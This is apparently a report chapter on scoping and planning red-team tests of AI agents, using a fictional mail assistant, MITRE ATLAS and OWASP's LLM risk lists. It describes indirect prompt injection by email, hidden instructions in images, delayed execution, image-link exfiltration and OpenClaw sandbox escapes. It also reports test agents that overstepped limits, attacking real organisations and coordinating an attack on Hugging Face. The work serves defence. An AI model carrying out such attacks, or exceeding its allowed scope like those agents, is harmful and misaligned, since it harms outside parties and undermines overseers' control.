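The host specifies the scope, the attackers that matter most, and the evidence it wants at the end, such as a report or a demonstration. The red team advises on these from experience, then keeps to the host's goals and the agreed threat model. The parts company would want a full record of each successful attack, from the incoming message to the outgoing one, because a screenshot of the last reply wouldn't give its engineers enough information to fix much. If the testers noticed that the assistant gave customers wrong delivery dates, they would write it down and go back to looking for invoices.

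The host also gives legal protection to testers who act in good faith, and the testers agree to stay within the limits. This protection is harder to promise for AI products because the model often belongs to another company. Sinha and colleagues report that the usage policies of leading model providers often don't protect good-faith security research. The parts company can permit attacks on its own mail server, but it needs the provider's agreement before testers send hostile prompts to the model. Otherwise, the provider might mistake the testers for criminals and suspend the account the real assistant depends on.

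Both sides need to know in advance what will happen when the testers find a flaw. The host sets the procedure for reporting it and allows publication after a grace period. The rules also assign responsibility for coordinated vulnerability disclosure, which means reporting a flaw privately to those who can fix it and publishing after an agreed time. If the host takes this on, it keeps the red team informed, and the red team should consider asking if it hears nothing. The two sides should settle this early for the mail assistant, because a flaw might lie in the provider's model or in mail software that thousands of other companies use.

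Some rules protect the people involved. If the test covers psychological harm, Sinha and colleagues want the host and the team to limit the testers' exposure to disturbing material and to offer support afterwards. The mail test is unlikely to need this, but it needs a named person at the company who can stop the work at any hour, and a rule that testers delete any real customer data they find.

### Limits that the system enforces

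People can read and follow the rules of engagement, but a test of an agent also includes software that acts without a person's approval at each step. The testers may also use their own agents to carry out attacks. Two tests in July 2026 showed what can happen when the limits on such software are weak. Both measured how well AI models could hack, rather than how secure a product was.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, ran hacking exercises 122 times with seven models on simulated networks. In 10 of the runs, an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations on the internet, according to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026). AISI's investigation found no resulting real-world harm. The institute had deliberately allowed internet access, partly so the agents could download tools. Nobody had told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because the instruction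 had seemed unnecessary for models trained to behave well. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, which AISI published in October 2026, examines the causes further.

In the second test, run by OpenAI, about 1,200 agents that the company had meant to isolate from one another found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. These figures come from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR read the agents' written reasoning and found that agents had recognised the attack as outside their assigned task and joined it anyway. So even if someone had written the missing instruction, AISI could not have relied on agents to follow it.

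Telling a model that a barrier exists doesn't create one. Anthropic reported four incidents in hacking evaluations built by one of its partners. The partner told the model it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the open internet.

AISI concluded that containment should not depend on a model complying with its limits. It now requires a justification for internet access and is adding monitoring that can block forbidden actions as they happen. It also admitted that it had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models and had been too slow to reconsider as models improved.

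Badly designed tasks contributed in both cases. Some of AISI's instructions contained errors that led the agent to believe it couldn't succeed by permitted means, and many of the OpenAI agents that looked for ways to cheat had impossible tasks. So before an automated test starts, somebody should check that the goal is achievable within the rules.

For the mail assistant, the testers could work on a separate copy of the system, filled with invented invoices. Its mail server would accept and record every outgoing message but deliver none. The assistant would behave as if it had sent the message, and the testers would get their evidence without any risk to a real customer. They would close all other network connections except the one to the model's provider, and a person would watch the test, able to stop it.

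Blocking internet access and testing a copy of the system both make a test somewhat less realistic. AISI allowed internet access partly because a human attacker would have it, and a copy of a company's system may differ from the original in its permissions or filter settings. The company would have to compare the two before relying on the results, since a system-level test should find flaws such as wrongly set permissions.

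### Scoping faults and their traces

Most readers of a red team report were not present when the client and testers agreed on its scope, but they can still detect many faults from what the report contains or omits. Sinha and colleagues name several common ones, including focusing only on the model, overlooking easier ways to achieve the same goal, and using threat models that are unstated or not based on real attacks. The table adds others that follow from the mail assistant example.

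| Fault in the scope | How it shows in the report |
|---|---|
| The team tested only the model | Every finding consists of a prompt and a reply, with nothing about permissions, tools, logins or servers |
| Nobody chose an attacker | The findings refer to "a malicious user", and the severity ratings take no account of who would gain |
| The testers had more access than the attacker would | The steps to reproduce an attack start from a staff account or a model without its usual safeguards |
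| The team ignored easier paths | The report describes an elaborate way to get something that a web search or a telephone call would provide |
| Nobody defined the harm | The report counts successful prompts but does not explain what any of them would let an attacker do |
| The team mixed attacks with ordinary use | One total combines failures that took great effort with failures that any customer might meet |
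| Nobody wrote down the exclusions | The summary announces that the team found no serious problems, without listing what it left untested |
| The scope is out of date | The report gives no model version, or gives one that the company has since replaced |

A trace like this is a reason to ask questions, but it does not prove that the test was bad. A team may have started from a staff account because the client wanted to know what a criminal could do with a stolen password. That would be a good threat model if the report stated it.

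Testers who fail to produce the agreed harm may switch to an easier goal and then report the result as though it had been the aim from the start, which is hard to detect from the report alone. Sinha and colleagues advise teams to define the threat model as specifically as possible and adhere to it closely. The client can check whether testers kept to it by comparing the findings with a dated copy saved before the test.

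## Choosing attacks to emulate with MITRE ATLAS

A threat model specifies the attacker and the harm, but not the method. The mail assistant's testers still have to decide which attacks their fraudster would try, and be able to justify the choice. They can look for candidates in ATLAS (Adversarial Threat Landscape for AI Systems), MITRE's free catalogue of attacks on AI.

ATLAS is based on ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue of attacks on ordinary computer systems. MITRE (2026) describes ATT&CK as "grounded in real-world observations". According to MITRE's *Updates* (2026), the October 2026 edition has 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques for company networks, and entries for 178 groups of attackers. A tester hired to imitate a known group can look up how it works.

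ATLAS began on 23 October 2020 as the Adversarial Machine Learning Threat Matrix. A year later it had 30 techniques under 16 tactics, 14 of which came from ATT&CK, according to MITRE's *October 2021* (2021) release notes. The current data file, MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), also has 16 tactics, and 14 of them link to a counterpart in ATT&CK. The other two are AI Model Access, which covers the ways an attacker can reach a model, and AI Attack Staging, which covers preparations such as poisoning a model or training a copy of it to practise on.

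### Inside one entry

The entry for LLM Prompt Injection (AML.T0051) shows how the catalogue works. Prompt injection is a technique, meaning a method of attack. It belongs to the tactic Execution, the stage at which the attacker's instructions start to run. Three sub-techniques divide it by route. In Direct injection, the attacker types the instructions to the model; in Indirect injection, the model picks them up from a web page or other data; and in Triggered injection, an event in the victim's system sets them off.

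MITRE doesn't always use terms strictly. Its Direct injection category includes a user's attempts to get harmful content from the model, which are jailbreaks, but ATLAS also has a separate entry for jailbreaks. Two testers could therefore correctly file the same finding under different numbers.

ATLAS also lists mitigations, defences linked to the techniques they are meant to stop. One mitigation for prompt injection restricts an agent's use of tools while it handles untrusted data. For the mail assistant, that could mean blocking the send function whenever a stranger's message is in the model's context.

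Case studies are the closest thing ATLAS has to procedures. Each one describes how someone combined techniques in a single attack. One case study, copied on PromptRiskDB, a site that republishes ATLAS data, has ten steps, each matched to a technique. It is labeled "Exercise" because a researcher carried out the attack.

### Evidence grades

In September 2025 MITRE began to publish a maturity grade for every technique. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) defines three:

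- **Feasible:** the technique has worked in a research or academic setting.
- **Demonstrated:** it has worked in a red team exercise or a demonstration on a realistic system.
- **Realized:** a real attacker has used it in an incident.

In the July 2026 file, MITRE grades 45 of the 101 techniques as Realized, 51 as Demonstrated and 5 as Feasible. It therefore records no use by a real attacker for more than half of them.

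The grades matter for adversary emulation because, without them, a red team could invent an attack, MITRE could add it to ATLAS, and a second red team could copy it as adversary behavior even though no adversary had used it. But a team that tested only Realized techniques would not test an attack until it had been used against someone else. A sensible rule is to include a Demonstrated technique when it fits the attacker's access and budget, and to state in the plan that its use is expected rather than known.

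The grades are also easy to misread. LLM Prompt Injection as a whole is graded Realized, but its Indirect form, the one that threatens a mail assistant, is only Demonstrated. A tester who quoted the parent entry's grade would overstate the evidence for the indirect attack. Of the 45 Realized techniques, 17 carry only the platform label "Enterprise". These are mostly familiar methods such as phishing and the use of stolen accounts, so they are weak evidence of how often criminals attack AI itself.

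Some grades look wrong. MITRE lists Deepfake-Assisted Phishing as Feasible, the lowest grade, although the entry's description cites several real frauds, including one that reportedly cost the engineering firm Arup $25 million. It is worth reading an entry's references before relying on its grade.

### Growth since 2021

The catalogue has grown quickly, especially in the past year. The early 2026 row below comes from LatticeFlow AI's *MITRE / ATLAS* page. The latest number of case studies comes from an August count by EC-Council, a certification body for security professionals.

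| Edition | Tactics | Techniques | Sub-techniques | Case studies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2021 | 16 | 30 | 17 | 15 |
| September 2025 (version 5.0.0) | 15 | 66 | 46 | 33 |
| Early 2026 (version 5.4.0) | 16 | 84 | 56 | 42 |
| July 2026 | 16 | 101 | 77 | 57 |

Many of the recent additions to ATLAS concern agents. For version 5.0.0, MITRE worked with Zenity, which sells security for AI agents, to add 14 techniques and sub-techniques from a catalogue that Zenity had started. These include planting false instructions in an agent's memory, finding out which events trigger the agent, stealing passwords from its configuration files, and using its tools to send data out, which is close to what the parts company fears. In October 2025 MITRE added the tactic Lateral Movement, for attackers who move from one system to another, and noted that agents are attractive targets because they often have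 more permissions than an ordinary user's account.

MITRE now updates ATLAS monthly. In *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, Cunningham and Dotter (2026) credit a project that began in 2024 with adding more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques and more than 20 case studies. The contributors were large users of AI, such as JPMorganChase, Lloyds Banking Group and Siemens, and security vendors, such as CrowdStrike and Fortinet.

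ATT&CK changes too, and the two catalogues can become inconsistent. In April 2026 MITRE split ATT&CK's Defense Evasion tactic into Stealth and Defense Impairment (MITRE, *Updates*, 2026), but the July edition of ATLAS still listed Defense Evasion as a single tactic. A test plan should therefore give the edition of each catalogue next to the technique numbers.

### The OpenClaw investigation

OpenClaw is an open-source personal assistant that people run on their own devices and talk to through messaging apps. It became popular in January 2026, and security researchers immediately began taking it apart. On 9 February, MITRE (2026) published an investigation of four of their attacks, the most recent of them six days old:

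- A researcher found hundreds of OpenClaw control panels open to the internet, took passwords for connected services from the configuration file, and then used the chat window to get full control of the container (the sealed-off environment) in which the agent ran.
- Researchers published a poisoned "skill", an add-on with a hidden malicious prompt. They also exploited weaknesses in the skill registry to make the add-on look trustworthy, and it passed 4,000 downloads within an hour.
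- A researcher built a web link that took over the victim's computer after one click. The attack used an ordinary web flaw to change the agent's settings, switch off its requests for confirmation and escape from its sandbox.
- The security company HiddenLayer put hidden instructions on a web page. When the agent read the page, it ran a script that planted further instructions in its future prompts, so that the attacker could keep sending it commands.

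MITRE's analysts translated each attack into ATLAS techniques and drew all four as paths on one graph. They then looked for recurring techniques and found direct and indirect prompt injection, use of the agent's own tools, and changes to its configuration. Sundar (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques*, calls these "chokepoint techniques that adversaries rely on". The analysts also identified seven new techniques.

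Defenders benefit from identifying chokepoints, the steps that many attacks share. If several attack paths pass through the agent's tools, a good control on the tools blocks all of them, however the attacker got in. Testers with little time can concentrate on these steps.

But four attacks are a small sample, and researchers carried out all of them. The steps that recur on the graph are the ones they chose to show during two weeks of intense competition over one product. Criminals might rely on the same steps, or they might find it easier to steal a password. MITRE used maturity as a stand-in for real-world likelihood, which is reasonable without a better measure, but a demonstration shows only that an attack can work.

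Ordinary software flaws also caused much of the damage. An exposed control panel, a weak registry and a web flaw were each essential to one of the attacks, so a team that emulated only the prompt injection in the investigation would have missed part of what the attackers did.

In February, MITRE graded the destruction of data through an agent's tools as Demonstrated. By July, new evidence had led MITRE to regrade the technique as Realized.

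### From a threat model to an emulation plan

ATLAS doesn't tell a tester which of its techniques to use. A workable method has five steps:

1. Put the attacker's access at one end of a page and the harm at the other, and list the stages that must lie between them. ATLAS tactics are a good prompt for this, though few attacks need all 16.
2. For each stage, collect the techniques that could achieve it, from ATT&CK as well as ATLAS. Strike out any that need access, money or time the attacker lacks.
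3. Write down the evidence that this kind of attacker uses each remaining technique, and how strong it is. The company's own incident records come first, then reports of real attacks, then demonstrations.
4. Arrange the chosen techniques so that each one produces what the next one needs, and decide what the attacker would do if a step failed.
5. Turn each technique into a procedure, with the exact actions, the number of attempts, the result that will count as success, and the alert or log entry that the defenders ought to see.

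A data-flow diagram helps with the list of stages because it shows which parts of a particular product are connected, which a catalogue can't do. OpenClaw's *Threat model (MITRE ATLAS)*, written by the project's community, combines ATLAS with such diagrams and starts from a list of the components in scope.

To get an invoice through the mail assistant, the fraudster has to learn that software is reading the mail, get it to obey, have it find an invoice, and have it send the details out. The threat model has already ruled out methods that need the inside of the model. Publishing a poisoned mail tool drops out too, because the fraudster has only three weeks and would have to wait for the company to install it. Four techniques remain:

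| Order | Technique and grade | What the fraudster does | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Active Scanning (Realized) | Asks an ordinary question about a machine part and studies the reply for signs that software wrote it | ATLAS describes this use of email, but the grade covers every kind of scanning |
| 2 | LLM Prompt Injection: Indirect (Demonstrated) | Sends a message containing instructions meant for the assistant | HiddenLayer's attack on OpenClaw through a web page, and a security vendor's report of attacks by email |
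| 3 | Data from AI Services: AI Agent Tools (Demonstrated) | Gets the assistant to search old mail for unpaid invoices | Demonstrations only |
| 4 | Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation (Realized) | Gets the assistant to send what it found to the fraudster's address | A real theft of emails, but through a malicious mail tool |

Trellix, the vendor in the second row, reports that attackers are using emails and documents to take over OpenClaw agents. This is the most relevant evidence in the table because it concerns real attackers and the same route into the system. However, Trellix sells protection, its claim is about a different product, and it does not show that invoice fraudsters have adopted the method.

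The theft in the fourth row needs a similar caution. MITRE cites a case in which people connected a poisoned email tool to their agents and it stole their messages. The data left through an agent's tool, as it would at the parts company, but the thief controlled the tool and didn't have to manipulate a model. A grade of Realized applies to the technique, and attackers may not have tried the route that leads to it.

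In the company's records, all of last year's forged payment requests were ordinary emails and none involved the assistant. A plan limited to methods that this company's fraudsters are known to use would therefore leave out prompt injection.

The method is worth including because sending an extra message takes almost no effort, and one success could expose every unpaid invoice. It is therefore reasonable to expect attackers to try it, and the plan should describe it as an expectation.

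The records also justify testing a second, shorter path. The staff login page is in scope, and Valid Accounts, the use of somebody's real username and password, is a Realized technique that ATLAS shares with ATT&CK. The testers would try to get in with weak or leaked passwords and read the invoices directly. The company has 13 days left after the time for free exploration, and might use one for scanning, eight for the assistant and four for the login page. If the testers got in through the login page on the first morning, the managers would learn that it was a more urgent risk than the new assistant.

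An attacker who fails will try something else, so the plan needs alternatives. If the company's filter stops the first messages, the testers could hide the instructions in an image or a scanned invoice. ATLAS mentions this variant, and it would look natural in this inbox. If the assistant can't send mail while it is reading a stranger's message, the testers could word the instructions to take effect during a clerk's next request. MITRE lists this technique as Delay Execution of LLM Instructions, grades it Demonstrated, and describes it as a way around that kind of control.

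The plan also lists what the testers expect to observe at each step. The third step succeeds if the assistant's log shows a search for invoices that no clerk requested, and the fourth if the test mail server records an outgoing message with an invoice number, amount and due date. If the search happens but no message goes out, the company knows that its defences stopped the attack at the fourth step.

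Cunningham and Dotter describe MITRE's first emulation playbooks for AI, which are ready-made plans for prompt injection against an organisation's chatbot and let the tester choose the model. MITRE plans to connect them to Caldera, its program for automating adversary emulation. The playbooks would save the parts company some work, but they are written for a chatbot that takes its input from a person in a conversation. The testers would have to change the delivery step to use email and add the search and sending steps.

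### Attackers who use AI

Evidence about how attackers use AI is much better than evidence about how they attack it. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned from its Claude models for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. They summarised each account's activity and matched it to ATT&CK. They recorded 13,873 actions, which covered 482 techniques and sub-techniques and all 14 tactics in the version they used.

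Most of these people wanted help with preparation. About 69% used Claude to develop tools, mainly malware, and about 65% used it to disguise files or code. Only 54 accounts, or 6.5%, used it to move from one machine to another inside a victim's network. These accounts had the highest average risk scores, which Anthropic based on the attacker's profile, the model's contribution and the possible damage. The share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second, though Guru and colleagues say better detection may explain some of the rise.

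Very little of this bears on whether a criminal would attack a mail assistant, because the accounts used a model as a tool and their targets were mostly ordinary computers. A report that cited the 13,873 actions as proof of a threat to AI products would confuse attacks that use AI with attacks on AI. It is easy to make the same mistake with ATLAS, because it lists criminal uses of AI, such as Generate Deepfakes and Generate Malicious Commands, alongside attacks on AI systems.

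The study does help with another part of the threat model, the attacker's resources. The parts company described its fraudster as moderately skilled, with publicly available AI tools. Guru and colleagues found that technical skill was only weakly related to the rest of an account's risk score (a correlation of 0.28, where 1 is a perfect match), and that 80% of the accounts had used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. So the testers should have a coding agent too, and the company shouldn't assume that a technical obstacle will stop a moderately skilled fraudster.

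The sample has its own bias because it includes only people whom Anthropic caught using its models and who left enough detail to classify. It omits attackers who hid their purpose well or ran a model on their own machines.

### Where the catalogue falls short

The Anthropic data also show that a list of techniques describes an attacker poorly. Across all the accounts, the number of techniques was only weakly related to the risk score. The most dangerous actor in the study, a group that spied on governments and critical infrastructure with Claude Code, used 30 techniques, fewer than several accounts rated low risk. The group stood out because its AI agent joined the techniques into a continuous operation and made decisions along the way, with little human involvement.

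A test can have the same defect. Suppose the testers confirm each of the four steps against the mail assistant separately, using a staff account for the search and a handwritten command for the outgoing message. They could mark all four steps as covered in ATLAS without testing whether the fraudster can complete them in order, starting from one email, as the attack requires.

A tick also doesn't show how hard the team tried. One clumsy message and 200 carefully varied ones both count as "tested for indirect prompt injection". MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense (CTID) has found a similar problem among defenders, who colour in a chart of the ATT&CK techniques their companies can detect. CTID's *Blog Posts* describe a method that also measures how many ways of carrying out a technique a company can detect, and how well it detects them. Anyone judging a red team report can similarly ask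 for a list of the procedures the team tried under each technique, including the ones that failed.

Reported cases are a biased sample of attacks. Researchers publish attacks that are new and that worked, usually against products people are already talking about. Victims often keep quiet, and some never learn that an assistant leaked their data. If ATLAS has few cases of fraud through mail assistants, criminals may rarely attempt it or companies may not log enough to notice it, and we can't tell which from the grades.

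Companies that sell AI security also supply some of the ATLAS entries. Zenity helped write the agent techniques, and HiddenLayer carried out one of the four OpenClaw attacks. These companies benefit when a threat to agents looks serious and has an official number. But they also monitor customers' systems and employ specialists to study them, so excluding these companies would make the catalogue less useful. A red team can guard against this bias by tracing an entry back to its case and checking whether someone without a product to sell has reported the same thing.

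Finally, attackers can use a technique before it has been catalogued. Monthly releases have shortened the delay, and MITRE took less than a week to respond to the last of the OpenClaw attacks, but behaviour that doesn't fit the existing categories takes longer to add. In June 2026, Guru and colleagues reported that ATT&CK had no entry for an AI agent that runs a whole attack and chooses its own next move, the trait that best identified their most dangerous actor. The October edition added techniques that involve AI and a record of an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government systems. A tester who planned only from the catalogue that summer would have found no entry for the agent's most important ability, although attackers had been using it since at least the previous autumn.

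## Setting priorities with OWASP's risk lists

MITRE does not rank the techniques in ATLAS by importance. Many companies with little time for security take their starting point from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP). OWASP is best known for its Top 10, a short list of the most serious risks in web applications. Its GenAI Security Project publishes a similar list for applications built on large language models (LLMs).

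According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, OWASP designed the list to help developers, data scientists and security specialists set priorities. Each entry describes a risk, gives examples of attacks and suggests defences. That is enough to alert a developer to prompt injection, but a tester also needs to know who is attacking which product, how many attempts to make and what counts as success. OWASP publishes its testing procedures separately.

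### Three editions

The first edition of the list appeared in 2023. Its founder, Steve Wilson, told ReversingLabs, a software security company, that the risks were purely theoretical back then. Wilson now considers prompt injection unavoidable, though it at first seemed comparable to SQL injection, an old flaw in web applications that careful programmers can largely avoid.

The 2025 edition of OWASP's list, published in November 2024, added entries for leaked system prompts (the operator's standing instructions to the model) and for weaknesses in the search systems that supply a model with documents. Tenable's *What You Must Know About the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications* describes how OWASP also widened "denial of service" into "unbounded consumption", which includes attacks that run up the victim's computing bill.

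In August 2026 OWASP kept the top two risks in place and moved the other eight:

| 2026 | 2025 | Risk | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Prompt injection | Input makes the model behave in ways the developer did not intend |
| 2 | 2 | Sensitive information disclosure | The application reveals personal data, trade secrets or passwords |
| 3 | 6 | Excessive agency | The model has more tools, permissions or independence than its job requires |
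| 4 | 3 | Supply chain | A model, dataset or software package from outside contains a flaw or a malicious change |
| 5 | 4 | Data and model poisoning | An attacker corrupts the data that shapes the model's behaviour |
| 6 | 10 | Unbounded consumption | Requests use so much computing power that the service fails or the bill becomes unaffordable |
| 7 | 9 | Misinformation | A person or a program acts on an answer that is credible but false |
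| 8 | 7 | Hidden context exposure (formerly system prompt leakage) | Outsiders extract the operator's instructions, tool descriptions or other hidden text |
| 9 | 8 | Vector and embedding weaknesses | Flaws in a search by meaning let people read or corrupt documents they should not reach |
| 10 | 5 | Improper output handling | Other software runs or displays the model's output without checking it |

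OWASP defines prompt injection broadly. Its entry covers input from legitimate users as well as attackers, so it takes in jailbreaks too.

The change of edition can confuse readers of test reports, because "LLM03" meant supply chain in 2025 and means excessive agency in 2026. The Taiwanese blogger Eric (2026) found in *OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 全覽* that OWASP's main page for the list still presented the 2025 edition as the latest on 12 August, more than a week after the new one came out. A report should therefore give the year with every risk number.

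### Votes and incidents

OWASP based the earlier editions on practitioners' judgement. For 2026 it also collected records of 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms caused by AI. Of these records, 6,639 (about 86%) had enough detail for classifiers, which are programs that sort text, to assign them to a risk. In the final ranking, the community's vote counts for three-quarters and the incident record for one-quarter, as the security company Invicti explains in *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026).

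The project's leaders told ReversingLabs that they did not want one noisy year of data to override the judgement of so many practitioners. They think a quarter is enough to move an entry when the vote and the record differ widely.

An invented example shows how much the weights matter. Suppose the vote and the incident record each give a risk a score from 0 to 1, and the two combine like this:

score = 0.75 × vote + 0.25 × incidents

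With the vote weighted at 75% and incidents at 25%, a risk that practitioners fear but that rarely appears in the record might score 0.9 on the vote and 0.1 on incidents, for a total of 0.675 + 0.025 = 0.70. A risk that worries them less but occurs often, with scores of 0.6 and 0.9, gets 0.45 + 0.225 = 0.675 and ranks lower. If the vote counted for 70%, the totals would be 0.66 and 0.69, and the order would reverse. This calculation is an illustration, and OWASP may combine votes and incidents differently.

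With these weights, a risk that leads another by more than a third of the scale in the vote stays ahead regardless of the incident record. The weighting may also explain why misinformation rose only from ninth to seventh. Practitioners ranked it near the bottom, but it ranked near the top in the incident record, the widest gap on the list.

Some of the "incidents" in the record may not be attacks, because vulnerability databases can list a flaw before any criminal uses it. Incident counts also don't measure damage. Mend.io, which sells software security tools, concludes in *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* that "the most expensive failures" are those with no attacker. The high count for misinformation shows that such failures are common, but not how much they cost.

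### Why prompt injection is still first

If OWASP had used only the raw incident counts, prompt injection would have dropped out of the top ten. OWASP attributes the low count to a "defense effect," in which few clear cases reach a public database because companies work hard to stop prompt injection.

This is plausible, but anyone could say the same of any feared risk with few recorded incidents. It is also hard to reconcile with Wilson's view that attackers' techniques are improving faster than models' ability to detect them. If good defences are keeping the number of incidents low, companies with poor defences should still be having many.

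Some cases may be missing because nobody records them as prompt injection. In *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild*, Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues (2026) examined security advisories on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The advisories label ordinary coding flaws, such as command injection, but have no field to show whether a language model was involved. Two of the researchers assigned OWASP's 2025 headings by hand to a random sample of 100 advisories about packages that implement or may support language models. They found supply chain risks in 44%, excessive agency in 20% and prompt injection in 18%.

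The sample is small and covers only open-source software, and an advisory describes a flaw whether or not anyone has exploited it. Even so, prompt injection ranked third in this sample and outside the top ten in OWASP's data, so how common it appears depends heavily on which records people collect and how they sort them. There may be more cases that victims haven't reported, a problem that also leaves gaps in ATLAS.

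Practitioners may also be voting on what they expect to happen. Jason Soroko of the security company Sectigo told ReversingLabs that programmers can't reliably separate instructions from data in a model's input the way they can in a database query. Defences therefore make an attack less likely to succeed but don't rule it out. *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Ariel Fogel, an OWASP researcher, called prompt injection an "unresolved problem" at a conference in June. Models are also processing more material from strangers, including images and audio that can hide instructions. These are good reasons to expect successful attacks, but they don't show how many criminals will attempt them.

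A less flattering explanation is habit, since prompt injection was already first when the risks were theoretical, and people who have spent three years working on a problem are likely to rank it highly. Some also have a commercial interest. Constantin (2026), in *The hardest AI security problems now live in what an agent is permitted to do*, notes that Wilson, who co-led the 2026 edition, is an executive at the security company Exabeam. But habit can't explain the whole vote, because practitioners changed their minds about other risks. Mend.io, for example, attributes unbounded consumption's rise in the ranking to their votes.

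Records of blocked attempts would help separate these explanations. They could show that companies are stopping large numbers of injections, which would mean the defence effect is real, or that hardly anyone is trying, which would mean practitioners have so far overestimated attackers' interest. For now, prompt injection's first place is a good reason to consider it in every threat model, but weak evidence that a particular fraudster will use it.

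### Why excessive agency rose

OWASP traces excessive agency to too many functions, too many permissions or too much autonomy. The mail assistant may have all three problems. It can write to any address, although most of its work is answering known customers. It can search everyone's old mail, no matter who has written in, and it sends replies without approval.

The case for moving excessive agency from sixth to third is stronger than the case for keeping prompt injection first, because both the vote and the incident record support the move. Michael Bargury of Zenity, quoted in OWASP's announcement (2026), said the vote and the record agree most clearly on this risk. Zenity has a commercial interest in that result, but Shifat and colleagues, who sorted different records by hand, also found excessive agency to be common.

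*なぜ今、OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 2026を読むべきか 第2回* (2026), a column by the Japanese IT company NTT Data Intellilink, observes that OWASP added little to the entry's text and infers that a risk people already worried about is now occurring in practice. Companies have given models more tools, so a misled model can do more damage.

Larry Maccherone, founder of the company Lumenize, told ReversingLabs that restricting agents is the wrong response. He argues that an agent needs freedom to find and repair its own security gaps, and that nobody can approve its behaviour in advance because it behaves differently on every run. This objection may be fair for an agent that maintains software. But the mail assistant doesn't repair itself, and the company can decide in advance which addresses it may write to, whatever text the model produces.

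### The separate list for agents

In December 2025 OWASP published the Top 10 for Agentic Applications, a list of risks for systems that plan and act. OWASP (2025) credits more than 100 contributors and a review board whose members include people from NIST, the European Commission and the Alan Turing Institute. The risks include hijacking an agent's behaviour, misusing its tools and abusing its identity and privileges. The list also includes rogue agents, which covers cases where the system itself is the adversary.

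The 2026 LLM list covers models used as components of an application, and the agent list covers models that take actions. Most products don't fit neatly under one list, so Mend.io suggests asking whether each product can call tools, whether it keeps information between sessions, and what it can write to.

The mail assistant has tools for searching mail and sending it, including to customers. It has no memory of its own, but it searches old mail, so a hostile message could influence it weeks after arriving. The parts company should therefore read both lists. The agent list would draw attention to the account the assistant uses, because a fraudster who controls the assistant can reach everything that account can.

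### The mail assistant's risks, ranked twice

The company could take its priorities directly from the LLM list, or it could rank the risks by how much each would help the fraudster in its threat model learn the details of an unpaid invoice. The second ranking below is an illustrative judgement made before any testing.

| Risk | OWASP 2026 | Threat model | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant can search all old mail and write to anyone without approval | 3 | 1 | It lets one misleading message expose every unpaid invoice |
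| The assistant obeys instructions in a stranger's email | 1 | 2 | Anyone can write to the published address at almost no cost |
| A clerk has a weak or leaked password | Not listed | 3 | The fraudster can read the inbox without involving the assistant |
| A clerk's mail program automatically loads images linked in the assistant's summaries | 10 | 4 | Invoice details could leave even if the company blocks the sending tool |
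| The search for old mail finds a hostile message planted earlier | 9 | 5 | It gives the fraudster a slower way to deliver the same instructions |
| The assistant reveals its hidden instructions | 8 | 6 | They help the fraudster to plan but contain no invoices |
| Somebody has tampered with the model or a mail tool | 4 | Outside this test | The company can't authorise an attack on its provider, and three weeks is too short to plant a tool |
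| Somebody has poisoned the training data | 5 | Outside this test | The fraudster has no access to it |
| A flood of requests runs up the bill | 6 | Outside this test | It produces no invoice |
| The assistant gives customers wrong delivery dates | 7 | Outside this test | It needs a separate test of ordinary use |

Sensitive information disclosure, second on OWASP's list, has no row because it is the harm the whole test is meant to find. The list puts methods, harms and the conditions that worsen harm in a single ranking. A diagram in OWASP's document separates them. Eric describes it as three rings, with entry points on the outside, amplifiers in the middle and impacts at the centre. Attacks move inwards, while defenders start from the impact they can least tolerate. Microsoft's AI Red Team gives much the same advice.

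The threat model reverses OWASP's top two risks because the company can't rely on the AI model to resist every deceptive message, but it can limit what happens afterwards. OWASP's leaders recommend the same approach, so their advice supports the threat model's order better than their own ranking does.

Improper output handling moves furthest, from tenth to fourth. A fraudster's message could get the assistant to include an image link in its summary for a clerk and hide an invoice number in the image's web address. If the clerk's mail program loads images automatically, it sends the number to the fraudster's server when it requests the image. Invicti reports that the 2026 entry now covers this channel explicitly, although the risk fell five places. The testers might reserve one of their eight days on the assistant for this risk.

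The LLM list doesn't cover weak passwords on the login page because they are an ordinary security problem. A company that scoped its test from the list alone would leave out the fraudster's most direct route.

The list is still useful for checking the exclusions once the threat model exists. The company excluded false replies because they don't help the fraudster. But misinformation ranks high in the incident record, which suggests that such failures are common, and a customer who stops a production line because of a wrong delivery date might cost the company more than a fraud would. The managers should have that risk tested separately. They might also set a spending limit with the model's provider, which they can do without a red team.

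### From a list to a checklist

Security teams use the lists not only to raise awareness but also to test systems, choose controls and document risks for auditors and boards, according to CyberSaint's *What is the OWASP Top 10 for LLM and Agentic AI*. HackerDNA's *OWASP LLM Top 10 (2026)* notes that the numbered headings appear in penetration test reports and AI red team findings. An appendix to the 2026 edition maps the ten risks to nine other frameworks, including ATLAS, which makes the headings convenient for compliance work.

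These uses are reasonable, since a shared vocabulary helps clients compare reports. But a client may then ask for "OWASP Top 10 coverage" because an auditor will recognise it, and a testing firm may offer ten small tests because they are easy to price, without anyone having to decide who would attack the product. When the new ranking came out, 7ASecurity's *OWASP AI Top 10 2026* (2026) told readers that the scope of their AI security testing, a service 7ASecurity sells, should change too. The parts company's assistant was the same in September as in July, so a new ranking alone would be a poor reason to test it differently.

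Testers who read the ranks as a measure of danger can also drop something important. Advait Patel, a security engineer who spoke to ReversingLabs, said that improper output handling fell in the ranking because other risks became more urgent, "not because output handling got safe". A team that cut the bottom three entries to save time would miss the image link in the clerk's summary.

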